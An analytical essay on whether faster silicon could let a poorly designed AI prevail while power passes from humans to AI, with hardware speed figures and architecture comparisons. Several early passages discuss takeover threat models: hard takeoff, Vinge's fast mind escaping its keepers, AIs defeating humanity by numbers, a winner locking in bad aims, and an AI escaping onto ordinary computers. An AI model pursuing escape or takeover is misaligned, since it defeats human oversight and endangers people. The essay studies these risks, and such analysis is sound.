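# Whether faster hardware could let poorly designed AI outcompete better designs when power changes hands

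## The argument and the two contests it covers

Computer chips carry out their basic operations far faster than nerve cells do. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes on more of the thinking that people used to do, a machine that thinks poorly could prevail over humans, or over other machines, because its hardware is fast. This matters most while control over resources and decisions is passing from people to AI systems, since a system that comes out ahead then might stay ahead for a very long time. Some people conclude that designers should first look for better ways to build AI.

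Suppose a program takes a million reasoning steps for every one a person takes, but reasons badly. It needs a thousand steps where a person needs one, and only one in a hundred of its attempts is right. It still makes a thousand attempts while the person makes one, and about ten of them are right. Such a program does well at opening a locked file, because it can test every candidate password. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty has no such test and can act on only one answer, so the roughly 990 wrong answers are a serious problem.

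### Terms

An architecture is the way a system's parts fit together to compute and learn. It is separate from the hardware, so the same architecture can run on a slow chip or a fast one. A crude design is an architecture that is clearly worse than an achievable alternative in some stated respect, such as how much computation it needs or how safe it is.

Speed has several meanings that are easy to confuse. Clock speed is the number of basic steps a chip takes per second. Latency is the time from receiving an input to producing a response. Throughput is the total work done per second, counting everything that happens in parallel. A computing centre that answers a million letters overnight but sends no replies until morning has very high throughput and poor latency. Serial speed is how fast a system completes steps that each depend on the one before, such as the lines of a long calculation.

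Adding chips easily raises throughput but barely raises serial speed. Sotala (2012) explains this limit with Amdahl's law in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, a survey of how a mind running on a computer might outdo a human one. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel on *n* processors, the job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). When *f* is 95%, a thousand processors make the job a little less than 20 times faster, and adding more can't push the speedup past 20. Sotala adds that extra parallel power could still help a mind follow more trains of thought at once and take more into account in a decision.

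It is also not obvious what counts as one step. The philosopher Ron Mallon gives the example of printing a document, which is one step for the person who presses the button and a great many for the computer that prints each letter. A ratio of a million to one therefore means little until someone specifies which steps are being compared.

The transition of power is the period in which control over resources and decisions passes from humans to AI systems. It could happen by force, in what Sotala and others call a "hard takeoff", where an AI quickly gains advantages and influence and becomes dominant before humans can react properly. It could also happen gradually, as companies, armies and ministries delegate one decision after another to software because it is cheaper or quicker.

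### The argument in five premises

The version below is a reconstruction, put together from remarks that several writers made separately.

1. Silicon is far faster than neural tissue.
2. Speed can make up for poor design.
3. So a crude design can win the contest for power.
4. The winner's design may persist.
5. So designers should seek better architectures first.

Premise 1 is fairly safe as a claim about components. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay for Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. But the argument depends on machines finishing whole thoughts faster. A chip that is a million times faster gives no advantage if its program needs a million times as many steps, one after another, to reach the same thought. If measurements showed that the extra steps cancelled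 out the chip's speed, premise 1 would fail for practical purposes.

Premise 2 is much less secure. It would be false if extra steps did little to reduce a poor design's errors on the problems that decide who holds power. That could happen because there is no way to tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones, or because the number of steps a crude method needs grows beyond what any hardware could supply. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, replying to the AI researcher Rich Sutton, disputes the related but broader claim that using more computation always wins. Chips built for one kind of network save energy, but in Brooks's view they only change where human intelligence has to be applied. Premise 2 probably holds for some problems and not for others. If so, the argument works only to the extent that the contest for power is decided by problems where more steps help.

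A machine that thinks well because it thinks fast may still fail to gain power. Sotala distinguishes intelligence from "optimization power", an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its allies and resources. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a room from a Japanese cartoon where time runs faster than outside. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for the room, and none that would change the world, partly because its users suffer heavy penalties and partly because of Amdahl's law. Most of these drawbacks either do not apply to a human brain running as software or can be remedied, so Gwern expects such a mind to use its extra speed quite effectively. Premise 3 would fail if the decisive events in a contest for power had to wait for things that faster thinking cannot speed up, such as construction or experimental results. It would also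 fail if the crude system's opponents were just as fast.

Premise 4 concerns lock-in, a state in which whoever or whatever holds power can keep its own design and aims from being replaced. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion post about Bostrom's later book, suggests that lock-in might not happen if an AI that is low in quality but well supplied with other resources works to improve its own quality. Such an AI would replace its crude architecture soon after winning.

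A winner could replace a clumsy architecture and still carefully preserve a bad set of aims. Sotala notes that a mind that alters its own motivations might become worse at pursuing its original goals, so it might try to prove in advance that a proposed change leaves those goals alone. Bostrom likewise wrote that humanity's future might one day depend on the initial conditions people create, and his main example was the design of an AI's goals. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for the winner's aims than for its architecture, and a designer who hopes to prevent a bad outcome would have to improve the aims as well as the efficiency.

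Premise 5 is a recommendation, and it follows from the other four only with further assumptions. These are that designers can recognise a better architecture before the transition is over, that their search does not make the transition more dangerous, and that they do not lose the race to people who skip the search. The second assumption might fail if the "better" design were only more powerful. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, doubted the third. He thought that any built-in rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it clearly less able than an unrestrained one, so competition among humans would favour the more dangerous models. If he is right, developers may abandon a design that is better because it is safer.

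### Two contests

The word "contest" in premise 3 covers two cases. A crude AI might compete with humans, in which case only the AI runs on silicon, or with a better-designed AI, in which case both can run on it.

The speed of chips relative to nerve cells bears directly on the contest with humans. Vinge used it to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in at home, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge thought the prisoner would surely find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. The example illustrates the value of speed well, but Vinge's prisoner has a normal human mind, so we can't infer from it how a fast mind with poor judgement would fare.

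Numbers, as well as speed, could decide this contest. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even human-level AI could defeat humanity by quickly coming to rival human civilization in total population and resources. In that scenario, the AIs win because there are so many of them, and each one could think at an ordinary human pace.

Premise 1 does not bear directly on a contest between two AI systems, because both can run on the same kind of chip and neither gains an advantage over the other from the slowness of neurons. A crude AI would need some other advantage. It might have more chips, suit the existing chips better, or have started earlier. A better-designed rival might also be slower for reasons connected with its quality, for example because people insist on checking its decisions. Each of these possibilities needs its own evidence.

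Sotala claims that small differences in speed matter between minds. A mind that is 10% faster gains more than an extra month over a year, which would let it outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources but without the speed advantage. This claim assumes equal skills, which a crude design and a better one by definition do not have. The crude design is also unlikely to be faster on the same hardware, because a better method often needs fewer steps. The same survey cites a figure from the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology: between 1988 and 2003, performance on a benchmark problem in production planning improved by a factor of about 43 million. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. On equal machines, the 1988 method would therefore be roughly 43,000 times slower, and its owner would need that much more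 hardware to match the newer method's speed. The ratio comes from a single, striking benchmark, so it is weak evidence about AI in general, but it illustrates how a better design can itself be a source of speed.

An early version of this second contest appeared in the trade press when the 80386 was a current chip. Tech Monitor, relaying a suggestion from the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the elegant approach to AI, with very complex software on modest machines, looked likely to lose to a brute-force method that tests every alternative at great speed on specialised circuitry. The reason was that hardware was progressing so much faster than software. The forecast compared the two approaches on unequal hardware, with the crude method running on the better machine.

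The two contests can also merge. Humans who have capable AI on their side are no longer limited to the speed of neurons, so a contest between people and a machine becomes largely a contest between machines.

### Speed and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, has a vocabulary for the ways in which a mind can surpass a human one. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is, as Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, paraphrase the book, at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, explains quality by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals: it is the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. (Bostrom has a further category,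 collective superintelligence, for systems composed of many smaller intellects.)

The standard example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a brain writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running a million times faster does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. But an emulation has the architecture of a human brain, which may be a very good one, while the crude AI of premise 2 starts from something worse. Showing that a fast human-like mind would be formidable is therefore not enough, and the argument needs a stronger claim than Bostrom's.

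Vinge made nearly the same distinction in 1993, between "weak superhumanity", which is only fast thinking, and "strong superhumanity". He asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight. A dog's mind running at a million times normal speed would live those thousand years in less than nine hours, but it probably still wouldn't learn algebra.

*Genius dogs*, a mailing-list post by Bostrom (1997), sets out the main steps of an argument that quality is only speed on certain problems. It starts with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows simple instructions on a tape and can compute whatever any computer can. A person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper, time and patience can carry out those instructions by hand. If whatever a superintelligence does is also computable, a person who ran fast enough could do it too by following a suitable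 program. Bostrom then extended the idea to twenty poodles. A trainer teaches them to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, and someone copies their brains into a huge computer, where they run back and forth along a virtual tape. The majority outvotes any bored dog that makes a mistake, and the group as a whole performs feats of genius.

Anders Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, answered that the ability to find good solutions is different from the ability to solve many problems in a given time. Speeding up a mind increases only the number of problems solved, and a dog in a computer remains a dog even if it lives for millennia. Sandberg and the argument he was answering can both be right. The poodles succeed because somebody else has supplied a program for general intelligence, and they only carry out its steps. A crude AI without such a program would have to find one, and searching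 for a good design is a hard problem of the kind a crude design may be bad at solving. The Turing machine argument establishes that enough speed plus the right program is sufficient, but it gives no reason to expect that speed alone will produce the right program, or produce it in time.

Speed could still lead to quality indirectly. A 2005 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) describes a human mind copied onto a fast computer as at first only "weakly superintelligent", but adds that it might then be possible to enhance its architecture until it was functionally superior to human intelligence as well. This example also starts with a human brain, and it is uncertain how much worse a design could be and still improve this way.

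In the 2009 essay, Bostrom also wrote that machines may have better architectures and ways of learning than humans, and that these gains, though harder to foresee, "may be even more important" than extra speed and memory. Bostrom was comparing machines with humans and gave no detailed argument for this ranking. The remark has more force in a contest between two machines, because both process faster than neurons but still differ in architecture.

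## How much faster silicon is than neural tissue

The case for premise 1 usually begins with single components. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, puts the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second and the clock speed of a modern microprocessor at about 2 billion ticks a second (2 GHz), which is ten million times as fast. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at 120 metres per second or less. Processors that communicate by light can send signals at up to 300 million metres per second, which is 2.5 million times as fast.

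Bostrom notes that because the brain's components are slow, anything it does in under a second can use little more than a hundred successive steps, so it has to do a great many things in parallel. Slow signals also limit its size. For any two of its parts to be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain has to be smaller than about a tenth of a cubic metre, whereas an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet.

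The ratio of ten million overstates silicon's advantage, because one clock tick does much less than one firing of a neuron. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives a more cautious figure. Yudkowsky and Soares start from transistors that switch billions of times a second and neurons that fire at most a hundred times a second, then assume that the work of one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. On these assumptions, a machine would think 10,000 times as fast as a person (a billion divided by 1,000, then by 100).

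The thousand operations represent a spike whose strength changes as it travels, so a circuit must update its record of the spike a thousand times in a row. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a very generous allowance because biological computation tends to be much more parallel than serial. They do not offer it as an estimate for fully simulating a neuron. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that took well over a thousand switches in series.

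The machine in this estimate has dedicated circuits for each neuron and already runs the right program, so the figure describes how much silicon could speed up a mind with a good architecture. Existing AI systems work differently and spend much of their time waiting for data.

### From clock ticks to tokens

Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objected that a chip's clock speed is a very poor guide to the speed of the AI running on it. A language model writes one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, and needs all the earlier tokens before it can produce the next. Erdil worked out how long one token takes on the chips of the time.

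The clock of Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that many companies used for AI, ticks slightly more than once per nanosecond. No useful computation finishes in one tick. Fetching data from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Starting a program on the chip adds more delay. As a result, the A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, for even the smallest matrix multiplication. Matrix multiplication combines two grids of numbers and makes up most of the work of a neural network. A multiplication that keeps most of the chip's circuits busy takes at least about 100 microseconds.

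A typical large language model had around 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that had to happen in sequence. That makes 200 multiplications per token:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

At 20 milliseconds per token, a model generates 50 sequential tokens a second. Erdil described this as not too far from human reading speed and concluded that the models at the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

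The calculation explains the slow speed of commercial services in 2024 well, but part of the limit is economic. The 100 microseconds apply only if the operator wants to use the chip efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second at a much higher cost per token.

### Many users at once

A chip that writes 50 tokens a second for one person can write thousands a second in total. The reason is clearest in the model that Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, built to replace such rough calculations. For each new token, a chip has to read all the network's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, and then do about two arithmetic operations with each. Suppose the network has *N* parameters of *p* bytes each, the chip reads *B* bytes and performs *C* operations per second,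 and it serves *b* users together. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per token = max(*pN*/*B*, 2*Nb*/*C*)

The number of users appears only in the second term, because one reading of the parameters serves every user. For a network of 70 billion one-byte parameters on a single H100, the successor to the A100, reading the parameters takes 21 milliseconds at the chip's peak speeds, and the arithmetic for one user takes 0.07 milliseconds. The operator can serve about 300 users at once before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. This raises total output from 47 tokens a second to roughly 14,000, while each user still gets 47.

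An operator can generate a single user's tokens faster by dividing the network among several chips, so that each has less to read from memory. But the chips must combine their partial results about four times per layer, which takes longer with more chips. Past a certain number, extra chips slow the system down, whereas under Amdahl's law they would only stop helping. In a simple version of the model, Erdil found that Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter network from Meta, could reach at most 234 tokens a second, on 26 H100s. GPT-4, assuming the architecture reported by outsiders, could reach at most 56, on 173 H100s. Communication delays between chips mattered more than how fast each chip could read its memory.

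Larger networks are slower, though less than proportionally. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that the time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a network a hundred times as large takes about ten times as long per token. Measurements of Google's PaLM models fit this closely. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token.

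In Erdil's fuller model, the maximum speed of the same 70-billion-parameter network rises only from 105 to 132 to 152 tokens a second over three successive generations of Nvidia chips. Speculative decoding helps more, since it can roughly halve the time per token. In this method, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, rejecting some in such a way that the final text has the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone. A slow, better system can therefore use a fast, crude one to gain speed without losing quality.

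### Faster hardware and what it costs

Some defenders of the component comparison reply by pointing to power density, the power a device uses per unit of volume. A desktop processor uses around 100 watts per square centimetre in a layer perhaps a millimetre thick, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre. A brain uses about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. Engineers commonly use extra power to raise clock speeds, so anyone who worked out how to run the brain's computations in silicon could probably run them far faster than the brain does. This argument also depends on someone first finding the right computations. In the meantime, extra power yields modest gains. *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, an announcement by the American chip company Cerebras, describes a 2026 system that delivers twice as much power to each chip so it can run at a higher frequency. Each chip is up to twice as fast as its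 predecessor.

Another way to gain speed is to build a chip for one particular network. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips, proposed giving each connection in a network its own multiplying circuit, like a synapse in a brain. At the H100's clock speed, such a machine would run one to two million times as fast as a brain. But by the engineer's count, an H100 has only about 564,000 of these circuits, and a network with 175 billion connections would need 310,000 times as many. Companies already run each copy of a large model on many chips, so the engineer took a rumoured figure of 128 H100s per copy of GPT-4 and estimated that the faster machine would need about 2,400 times as much hardware as that.

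Another participant in the discussion answered that the speed of light would limit a large enough machine. A single chip with 10<sup>15</sup> multiplying circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and signals would take so long to cross it that its clock could run at only about 300 kilohertz, which is still 300 times the one kilohertz that the engineer assigned to the brain. The engineer would divide the circuits among thousands of chips, each with its own fast clock, but messages between the chips would still delay each token. The engineer also said that one reason nobody builds such a machine is that the same silicon and electricity earn more when many users share slower hardware.

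A less extreme version now exists. Taalas, a start-up, built Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, into the circuits of one chip. The chip measures 815 square millimetres and has 53 billion transistors. It produces more than 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, so each token takes about 59 microseconds. According to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), its main drawback is that it runs only the built-in model, although users can make limited adjustments with small add-on sets of parameters.

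It is less clear how far hard-wiring extends to large models. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports about 12,000 tokens a second for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but that figure comes from a simulation. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* puts the configuration at 30 chips and reports it as already achieved. Hard-wiring also leaves some data traffic in place. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical Foundation Models* that a language model must keep fetching intermediate results for the text so far, which manufacturers can't build into a chip because they differ for every text. They propose going further and letting the physics of a specially made material, such as a block of patterned glass, carry out most or all of a network's computation, but this is still a research programme.

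Most of the fast systems in commercial use keep the parameters in memory on the processor, which is very quick to read but takes up a lot of silicon. Each chip in Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, which Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes, holds about 500 megabytes. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which uses separate memory chips, holds 576 times as much. A network of 31 billion parameters would fit easily on one Rubin but would fill about 62 Groq chips.

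Cerebras makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer. *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) describes one that is 57 times the size of an H100 but holds only 44 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would need at least twelve of these chips, which together contain as much silicon as about 680 H100s. Serial speed on this scale is expensive, and a poorly funded AI project, or an AI that had escaped onto ordinary computers, could not count on having it.

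### Token rates in 2026

Ordinary GPUs are now about ten times as fast as Erdil's 2024 estimate. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report up to 500 tokens a second per user on a model with 744 billion parameters, using a single server of Nvidia B200 chips. Programmers reached this speed by putting the whole computation for a token into one program that stays on the chips, so that start-up delays no longer accumulate. The delay in fetching data from a GPU's main memory has not improved over the generations, although the amount of data delivered per second has grown two- to threefold each time. In *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, SemiAnalysis therefore expects machines with on-chip memory to reach speeds per user that GPUs with separate memory cannot.

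Measurements support this. In May, Cerebras (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services, had timed the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest service on GPUs. In August, Er (2026) announced in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that one of OpenAI's leading models would run at up to 750 tokens a second, 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5, running at the usual speed for such models, was thus still producing only about 70 tokens a second, not far above Erdil's 50.

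Smaller models run faster. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on the Groq 3 LPX, against 870 for the next-fastest public service, but the Groq system handled one request at a time while its competitors were serving many customers. Nvidia showed 10,996 tokens a second on stage. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* gives more than 4,400 tokens a second on the newest Cerebras machine. Cerebras also says this machine exceeds 1,000 tokens a second on models with more than 10 trillion parameters.

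Comparing these rates with human speeds requires converting tokens to words. In the discussion under Erdil's post, a participant equated 50 tokens with about 20 words and put quick human typing at about one word a second. The conversion is cautious, since a token of ordinary English is often closer to three-quarters of a word. People speak at roughly two and a half words a second and read silently at about four. The comparison below uses these figures.

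| Model and hardware | Parameters | Tokens per second | Multiple of typing | Multiple of speech | Multiple of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's 2024 estimate for GPUs | typical large model | 50 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | undisclosed | 750 | 300 | 120 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 1 trillion | 981 | 390 | 160 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 on Groq 3 LPX | 31 billion | 3,431 | 1,400 | 550 | 340 |
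| Llama 3.1 on Taalas HC1 | 8 billion | 17,000 | 6,800 | 2,700 | 1,700 |

A complete task gives a similar result. Cerebras reports a test in which Kimi K2.6 read a 10,000-token request, reasoned about it and wrote a 500-token answer in 5.6 seconds. The same request took 163.7 seconds on the developer's service. A person would need about 17 minutes to read that much text and more than 3 minutes to type the reply, even without stopping to think. That is at least 200 times as long as the faster service took and about 7 times as long as the developer's took.

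These comparisons count words, but the amount of thought behind each word varies. A developer can always gain speed by using a worse model. The fastest model in the table is also the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter network that can do far less than Kimi K2.6. Part of the difference in speed comes from the hardware, but smaller models also run faster on identical hardware. When Cerebras opened its service in 2024, Willison reported 1,800 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter model and 450 for one with 70 billion.

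A participant in the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* claimed that whenever AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than humans. The replies included a counterexample from chess. In 1997 a chess program on an ordinary computer needed orders of magnitude more thinking time than the best humans to play as well as they did. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level at normal speed, but it needed a supercomputer. Silicon's advantage also varies enormously between tasks, and it was smallest on the task that called for the most general ability. Computers multiply large whole numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do, while a model writing 50 tokens a second was only about 20 times as fast as a typist.

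### How much the brain computes

Total throughput is a separate comparison from speed, because a brain does so much in parallel. Erdil estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. One H100 chip has about the same throughput, but it uses 700 watts while the brain uses 20.

Estimates of how many operations the brain performs per second are very uncertain. A simple method is to multiply the number of synapses by how often they fire. Wright and colleagues estimate that the brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, and Erdil puts their typical firing rate at 1 to 100 times a second. If each firing counts as one operation, the total is between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> per second. The true figure could be higher, because a living neuron behaves in more complex ways than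 an artificial one. Wright and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence may need networks with 10<sup>15</sup> parameters, or even 10<sup>18</sup> or 10<sup>21</sup>. The figure could also be lower, since these estimates are for imitating the brain's activity, and a different procedure might reach the same conclusions with much less computation.

If the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, it has enough capacity to run 2024 language models, which used between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token, at between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens a second. A typist produces about one word a second, so the brain performs hundreds or thousands of times as much computation per word as the models. Much of that computation goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, and nobody knows how much goes into choosing the word. The comparison still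 suggests that the models wrote faster partly because they did less computation per word.

Machines regain the advantage when there are many of them. According to StorageReview, one Cerebras CS-4, with three wafers, performs 750 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, equal to about 750 brains on the middle estimate. On the same estimate, humanity's 8 billion brains perform 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a second, and matching that would take more than ten million CS-4s. Wright and colleagues put the power that AI draws in data centres worldwide at 44 gigawatts. That would run about 63 million H100s, which together would perform just under 1% as many operations a second as humanity. This is only a rough figure, because newer chips do more with each watt and data centres also use power for cooling. Uncertainty about the brain alone could change it to 0.1% or 8%.

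Premise 1 therefore holds, but the advantage is much smaller than the clock speeds imply. A large, capable model on the fastest hardware writes a few hundred times as fast as a person types. A crude design that needed a thousand times as many tokens, one after another, to reach an equally good answer would be slower than the person, and on ordinary hardware the limit would be nearer 30 times as many. How large the gap is depends on the measure:

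| Measure | Brain or person | Silicon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component speed | about 200 Hz | about 2 GHz | 10 million |
| Signal speed | up to 120 m/s | up to 300 million m/s | 2.5 million |
| Token latency, as words written one after another | about 1 word per second | about 390 (Kimi K2.6) to 6,800 (Llama 3.1 8B) words per second | 390 to 6,800 |
| Total throughput | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for one brain | 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for one CS-4 | 75 to 7,500 |

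## What makes one architecture better than another

People who compare architectures may be thinking of efficiency, range, reliability, or safety and worth. A design that needs a thousand times as many steps as a rival is inefficient, but it may be excellent in other respects.

One design is more efficient than another if it needs less computation or data for the same result. Someone looking for a name in an alphabetical list of a million may need a million comparisons if they read from the top. Repeatedly checking the middle name and discarding the half that can't contain the target takes at most 20. Speed can make up for this kind of flaw, because a computer 50,000 times as fast can find the name just as soon by reading from the top.

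Range is the set of problems a design can solve. A single-layer perceptron, one of the earliest neural networks, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It cannot detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. Each weight must exceed *t* for the perceptron to answer yes when only that switch is on, and *t* must be zero or more for it to answer no when both are off. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds *t*, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both switches are on. Faster hardware does not correct this error, but a network with a second layer can get all four cases right.

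Reliability is how rarely a design fails at things it can do. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

Safety and worth concern what a system does once it has power. A program that allocates hospital beds could be fast, versatile and consistent, and still save money by turning away the patients who cost most to treat. A more efficient version would turn away the same patients while using fewer resources.

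### Strengths that come with weaknesses

Real systems often gain in one respect and lose in another. Most language models read text as tokens, which hides the individual letters. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) built a model that reads bytes instead, roughly one letter at a time in English. They converted it from Olmo 3, a token-based model with 7 billion parameters, using less than 1% of a typical training budget.

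| Measure | Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks about spelling and characters | 75.1% | 56.0% |
| Mathematics | 48.9% | 55.3% |
| Programming problems solved at the first attempt (HumanEval) | 40.6% | 49.0% |
| The same problems solved within 16 attempts | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| Bytes of text written per second | about 125 | about 150 |

Bolmo's lead in spelling comes partly from training exercises about letters, but it also beat a version of Olmo 3 that had trained further on the same material. The programming results matter more for premise 2. Olmo 3 does better if only the first answer counts, but Bolmo does better if someone can test 16 programs and keep one that works. Minixhofer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may depend on how much randomness they allowed in the models' choice of words.

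Ease of inspection can also conflict with efficiency. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most of the connections were zero, leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest set of parts that could do a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. These sets were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

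The researchers could then work out how a model did a task and predict where it would fail. To determine whether a list should close with one bracket or two, one model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did go wrong on long lists. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones to train and run. They are therefore very inefficient but attractive to anyone who has to check a system before trusting it, though the check might show that the system's aims are bad.

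### The brain as the usual standard

When people call current AI crude, they are usually comparing it with the brain. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, describes the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) as a very fast architecture running on a very slow substrate. A conventional chip has to fetch data from memory, but a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, so the brain can use nearly all its memory at every step. Around 2010, Cannell imagined rebuilding the cortex from 10<sup>14</sup> memristors, electronic components that behave somewhat like synapses. Cannell put the cost at about $200,000 and expected the result to think a million times as fast as a person. Memristors did not develop as hoped, and Cannell later called them overhyped.

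Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is close to the practical limits for a conventional computer. Much of the case rests on the cost of moving data. Suppose a GPU simulates a network with as many connections as a brain. At each step it has to fetch about 10<sup>15</sup> bits from memory chips about 3 centimetres away. Each bit costs about 10<sup>−19</sup> joules per nanometre, so one step costs:

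10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>−19</sup> × (3 × 10<sup>7</sup>) = 3,000 joules

At 100 steps a second, that is 300 kilowatts. The brain, which Cannell estimates runs on 10 watts, avoids most of this energy use because its connection strengths stay in place and only the neurons' signals move.

Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Energy use rises in proportion to speed, so an equally efficient electronic brain would use 10 watts at a thousand steps a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. With only 10 watts, a designer can build either a huge, slow memory or a tiny, fast one, and Cannell considers the huge one far more powerful. The brain also needs few steps, since people can recognise a complex scene in the hundred or so steps that fit into a second. Cannell concludes that no conventional machine could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware, and that the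 fastest possible minds would have to be brain-like.

Critics have objected that the 10-watt limit applies to an animal, whereas a data centre can use millions of times as much power. Optical or superconducting connections might also save much of the energy used to move data, although Cannell considers optical parts too bulky for short distances and superconducting ones impractical for the foreseeable future. Critics also disputed the claim that a much smaller brain would overheat. The essay calculates the brain's temperature as if it could lose heat only by radiation, but blood cools a brain and a heat sink cools a chip. Cannell answered that a given flow of coolant can carry away only a limited amount of heat.

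The most important objection here is that physics limits how efficiently a machine can perform each operation, but not how many operations a problem requires. Cannell's evidence that the brain needs few steps comes mainly from vision. The essay sets aside the methods people learn for harder work, such as finding new theories in physics, and concedes a strong case that brains are inefficient at multiplying large numbers. A person who searches a list from the top may have near-perfect neurons and still take 50,000 times as many steps as necessary. Cannell's case therefore leaves room for architectures that reason much better than people.

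### How much data brains and models need

The brain's clearest advantage over current AI is that it learns language from far fewer words. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Even openly published models routinely train on trillions. Children also get better at learning words as they go, so they learn more from each additional stretch of speech. Language models showed no such acceleration, even when trained on speech addressed to children.

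*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) estimates how much more language a neural network needs than a child to learn grammar. It uses BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair, so guessing scores about 50%. A network with 160 million parameters scored 74% after about 230 billion words, 2,300 times the roughly 100 million words a child has encountered by age 13. The network may need fewer words than this, because it may have learned most of its grammar early in training. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) found that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words and that going from 10 to 100 million helps less than one might expect. But models trained on 100 million words or fewer did not consistently reach human level on any test of syntax.

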